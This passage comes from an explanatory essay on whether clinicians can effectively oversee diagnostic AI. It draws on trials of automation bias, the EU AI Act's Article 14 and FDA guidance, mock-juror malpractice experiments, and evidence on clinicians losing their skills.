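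Designers could avoid this by having the program analyse the case and store its answer before it receives the doctor's, then show the two side by side. Storing the doctor's first opinion would also help a hospital monitor how much its doctors rely on the program. If the hospital later learned the true diagnosis, it could count how often doctors corrected the program's errors and how often they abandoned a right answer of their own. Without that record, the hospital couldn't tell whether a doctor whose final diagnosis matched the program's had reached it independently or deferred to the program.

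### Findings or a verdict

A program could also help doctors check its advice by listing the findings for and against each diagnosis without choosing one. The best evidence for withholding a recommendation comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion.

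A biased AI system swayed both clinicians and non-experts when it recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only attached a descriptive flag to the call. People would also have made unbiased decisions if they had ignored the flags, so this result doesn't show that accurate flags help.

Diagnosis trials offer only indirect evidence. The chatbot in *From Tool to Teammate* listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against them, set out points of agreement and disagreement with the physician, and criticised both sets of reasoning. Physicians using it gained far more than the two points that ordinary GPT-4 added in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring.

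The format may explain the difference, but so may other factors. Everett and colleagues showed physicians how to paste the whole case into the chatbot, and only 8% of those physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Neither trial had a group that got only a verdict from the customised chatbot. In about a tenth of the cases where physicians answered first, the chatbot left out the comparison it was supposed to produce.

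Hiding AI advice until a doctor has recorded a diagnosis might delay it past the point where it is most useful. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations (75%) when an AI system made suggestions during the consultation, and in 78 of 120 (65%) when it didn't. After adjustment, the gain was 12 percentage points (confidence interval 3 to 23). A doctor who sees a suggestion while the patient is still in the room can ask another question or examine the patient further.

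No trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to see either a verdict or a list of findings from the same diagnostic program, with some of the advice wrong. Such a trial would also need to check whether some clinicians benefit more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which explanations without a recommendation helped people with a high need for cognition more than others.

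The most useful list might be one of missing findings. If the triage note left out the woman's swollen calf, a list compiled from it would contain nothing against heart failure. A program that listed what would distinguish heart failure from a clot, and showed that nobody had compared her legs, would give the doctor something to check. This resembles the last column of the guided reflection table, except that the program does the part novices find hardest.

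### Letting software allocate the readers

Forcing functions still depend on a clinician noticing that the AI's advice is wrong. Another approach is to use AI to decide how much human attention each case gets. In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, software assessed each scan and determined whether it needed the standard two radiologists or only one. The radiologists did not have to pause or justify a decision before seeing the software's assessment.

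*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises three sets of results from a screening trial. In the first, which covered 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women for further tests with AI support and 2.0% without, and 1.5% in each group had a false alarm. The analysis of the full trial confirmed the gain in detection. The final results, published in 2026, concern cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

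| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support therefore found the extra cancers without raising more false alarms, despite doing much less reading. Fewer of the cancers that appeared between rounds were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer were at a more advanced tumour stage (38 against 48). These comparisons are only descriptive, but they suggest that the software's low-risk ratings weren't causing single readers to miss dangerous cancers.

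The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between rounds. The other 1.2 may be cancers that the next round would have found, in which case women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be cancers that would never have caused illness, in which case women were treated unnecessarily. The trial didn't measure this overdiagnosis. The software both allocated radiologists and supported their reading, so we also can't tell from the trial which of the two produced the extra detections.

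*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Among 900 people, the program detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. No specialist has to stay vigilant, but the program would miss about one case in eight, and no second reader would catch them.

Breast screening suits allocation by software because every woman has the same test for one disease, and follow-up shows which cancers the readers missed. Emergency departments have neither advantage. Software could rank breathless patients by their risk of a clot and send a second doctor to those at highest risk, but it would rank the woman with the swollen calf correctly only if someone had already examined her leg and recorded the swelling.

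## What oversight rules assume about clinicians

Even where software decides how much human attention a case gets, regulators in Europe and the United States expect a clinician to be able to check a diagnostic program's advice and reject it. Their rules make sense only if clinicians who know about automation bias can resist it, have time to check, feel free to disagree, and still know enough medicine to judge the advice. There is evidence on each assumption, and much of it is discouraging.

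### The European rules

The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what a developer must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
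- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The list covers what overseers can do and sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require two people to separately confirm a diagnosis.

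Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found no explanation in the drafting history for why the Act mentions it. They also argue that the Act divides responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems in a way that doesn't match the causes of the bias. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor sees.

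These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which the law firm Reed Smith confirms includes medical devices. Before the amendment passed, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into medical device law, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would then keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk duties. The member states' position prevailed, so the AI Act will apply alongside device law. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify devices, thinks developers would have had the same obligations either way, because the requirements would have moved into device law.

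The arrangement could still change. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

### The American guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches oversight indirectly, by deciding which software it regulates as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently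 review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, gives the details of this last condition. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the program is for, what information it needs, how they built it, what data they used and how it performed in tests. The program should also show what is missing or unexpected in the individual patient's data.

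The FDA counts both commission and omission errors as results of automation bias. It holds that the bias increases in urgent situations, when users can't adequately consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't qualify for the exemption. A program that suggested diagnoses to the emergency doctor treating the woman with the swollen calf would probably still be regulated as a device. A similar program for an outpatient clinic might be exempt.

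The guidance is now more relaxed about programs that offer a single answer. According to the software company Enzyme, the FDA worried in the 2022 version that automation bias was more likely when users saw one option instead of a list. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But software can estimate how likely a diagnosis is only from the information it has, which might not include the woman's swollen calf.

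### Whether awareness protects

Teaching doctors about biases has seldom made their diagnoses more accurate, and there is little reason to expect a different result for automation bias. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice misled physicians even though they had trained in evaluating AI output. In another experiment, with 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, and the students' confidence didn't reliably show whether they were right, according to the Hungarian news site Life.hu. This suggests that people can't rely on their own sense of certainty to warn them of mistakes.

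The 2026 amendment also weakened the EU's general duty on AI training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they must take measures to support its development. Judging by the trials of bias teaching, patients may lose little from this change if the training would only have warned staff that people trust machines too much.

More specific information could work better. The AI Act also requires developers to help overseers understand a system's limits, and the FDA wants doctors to see which data are missing. A doctor who reads "this program has no record of a leg examination" knows what to do next, but "beware of automation bias" leaves him to work out whether he is biased. Similarly, lists of diagnoses helped in some trials, while lists of biases mostly didn't. The comparison is only suggestive, because those trials tested doctors' own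 reasoning, not their use of AI.

### Whether clinicians have time

The FDA's rule on time-sensitive decisions accounts for the fact that some doctors can't review advice properly. But it is based on the urgency of each decision, and doctors can also run out of time because they have too many patients. Many of the Illinois residents said they had no time to use their card for rethinking a diagnosis, although it was meant for patients admitted at least 24 hours earlier. Article 14 doesn't mention time.

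Hospitals also buy AI partly to save the time that checking would take. Suppose a radiologist needs three minutes to read a scan alone and two with a program's help. She would save 80 minutes on 80 scans, but she would lose all of that if she had to look at each scan for a minute before seeing the program's answer. The Swedish mammography trial reduced radiologists' workload largely by sending most scans to one reader instead of two, so a hospital can't have that saving and keep two independent human readings of every scan.

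There is little direct evidence on how long clinicians spend checking AI in ordinary practice. The pathology experiment only partly supports the FDA's claim that automation bias increases under time pressure, because the countdown made harmful switches larger but not more common. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the agency bases its concern on a single source from 2004.

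### Whether clinicians are free to disagree

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a system, but a doctor who can do so may still fear the consequences. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November Axios article, Bettelheim (2026) reported on research into how mock jurors judge such doctors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

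More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists whose patients had sued them, one for missing bleeding in the brain and the other for missing a sign of lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. According to 2 Minute Medicine, participants answered one yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the main results for the brain bleed, from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and the Axios report.

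| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the disease. Bernstein calls the effect an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. Another explanation is that jurors blamed the radiologist for dismissing a correct warning. They might be just as harsh if the warning came from a colleague, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

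Jurors' hindsight may add to the penalty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors find it hard to excuse the specialist who missed it. An AI warning makes this worse for the radiologist, because the record shows that the AI pointed out the abnormality at the time. But real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, which could strengthen or weaken the penalty. Bettelheim adds that there are few legal precedents.

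The experiment also covers only one kind of disagreement, in which the AI raises an alarm and the doctor wrongly dismisses it. If a program told the emergency doctor that the woman had heart failure and he ordered a scan for a clot anyway, he would run little legal risk. The penalty would matter if the program warned of a clot and he didn't believe it, and his safest course would then be to order the scan. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which can raise costs and make patients anxious. The fear of lawsuits is therefore more likely to cause unnecessary tests than to stop doctors from looking for diseases the AI missed.

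In a later experiment by the same group, jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had checked twice. The 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* read about an emergency patient with sudden neurological symptoms who had a brain scan. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once. In the other, the radiologist looked before seeing the AI's result and again after the AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice, according to Penn State.

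This is a legal argument for asking doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. But both radiologists missed the bleed, so the second look legally protected the radiologist without helping the patient. A hospital that adopted the procedure to reduce lawsuits might end up documenting two quick looks at each scan.

Experiments on treatment have found a smaller penalty. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patients were then harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German laypeople and physicians. German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

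Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her physician accepted or rejected the advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
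|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.) In all six comparisons, participants rated the same treatment as less reasonable when the physician had gone against the AI. The gap among Americans was 0.42 points for both doses. Two of the six gaps, one in each German group, could easily be due to chance.

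Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily deter doctors from using AI. The more relevant finding for oversight is that participants judged disagreeing with the AI to be slightly less reasonable. Even the least popular decision had an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find it reasonable. The researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants, mostly for reasons such as failed attention checks, and the study concerned a chemotherapy dose, which differs from a diagnosis.

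In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that causes harm. Depending on their wording, laws protecting physicians might cover a doctor who followed wrong AI advice but not one who wrongly rejected good advice, which would make disagreeing with the AI relatively riskier than it is now.

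### Whether clinicians keep their skills

A doctor can catch an AI's errors only if she can still judge the case herself, and she may lose that ability if she stops practising it. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Across 1,443 procedures, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards, according to Life.hu.

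If the procedures were split evenly between the two periods, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers couldn't prove that AI caused the fall, because they didn't assign patients at random. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, for example because doctors used AI for the people at highest risk.

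A Norwegian study published in 2026 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in their unaided performance. If those procedures had all been done without AI and split evenly, the study would have had a good chance of detecting a fall of about four points. Some probably involved AI, which would have made the study less sensitive. With only 13 doctors, improvement in some could also have hidden a decline in a few others. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because clinics may differ in how much their doctors rely on the software and how often they still work without it.

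Neither result directly measures the skill that oversight requires, which is noticing, while using the software, a growth that it didn't highlight. A doctor could do this badly even if her unaided performance were unchanged. Trainees may also be at greater risk than experienced doctors. If diagnostic skill comes from many cases with feedback, as the McMaster researchers argue, a resident who sees the software's answer first gets less practice in reaching her own.

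In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over 15 to 20 years, he says, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many complications without opening the abdomen. This is a good argument for accepting the loss of skills that a technology replaces, but a weaker one for diagnosis under human oversight, where the doctor is supposed to use the old skill to check the new technology. A hospital that accepts the loss of diagnostic skill should also stop counting on the doctor as a safeguard.

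### Reasons to keep human review

"Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Human review can even reduce accuracy when a program is rarely wrong. But some arguments for oversight don't depend on doctors being more accurate than the program.

One argument for having a doctor check every case is accountability. A harmed patient needs someone who must explain the decision and can face consequences for it, and without a responsible doctor, the hospital and the developer might blame each other. But a law could make the hospital or the developer answerable without requiring a doctor to check every case. Holding the doctor responsible can also be unfair. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors,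 health systems or regulators, and argued that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator". If a doctor has no realistic chance of catching an error, making her responsible for it protects the developer more than the patient.

Patients may also want a person to make the decision, or at least to discuss it with them, and this is reasonable even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis. Their wishes also affect what should happen after the diagnosis. The woman with the swollen calf might refuse to stay in hospital, or might fear bleeding from a blood thinner more than another clot. Someone has to ask her, and a program that only ranks diagnoses won't. This supports keeping a doctor in the conversation, though it doesn't show that the doctor should overrule the program about whether there is a clot.

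The strongest argument concerns patients unlike those on whom the developers built and tested the program. The FDA wants developers to describe their data so that professionals can judge whether the program suits their patients, including groups in whom its performance is untested or varies widely. MedINT's *Clinical Evidence is Growing Rapidly* (2026) describes a study in which language models often missed important details in complex cases, such as a decision about anaesthesia for a caesarean section in a woman with a rare clotting disorder. MedINT sells a service that combines AI with human checking, so it has an interest in this finding. The study also found that physicians' satisfaction with the AI's answers didn't track how accurate the answers were, which suggests that doctors may miss errors in the cases where review is most needed.

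Doctors are better placed to correct a program when they have information it lacks. The emergency doctor can correct the program about the woman's heart failure without being a better diagnostician, because he can look at her leg. A radiologist who has only the same scan as the program must rely on reading it differently.
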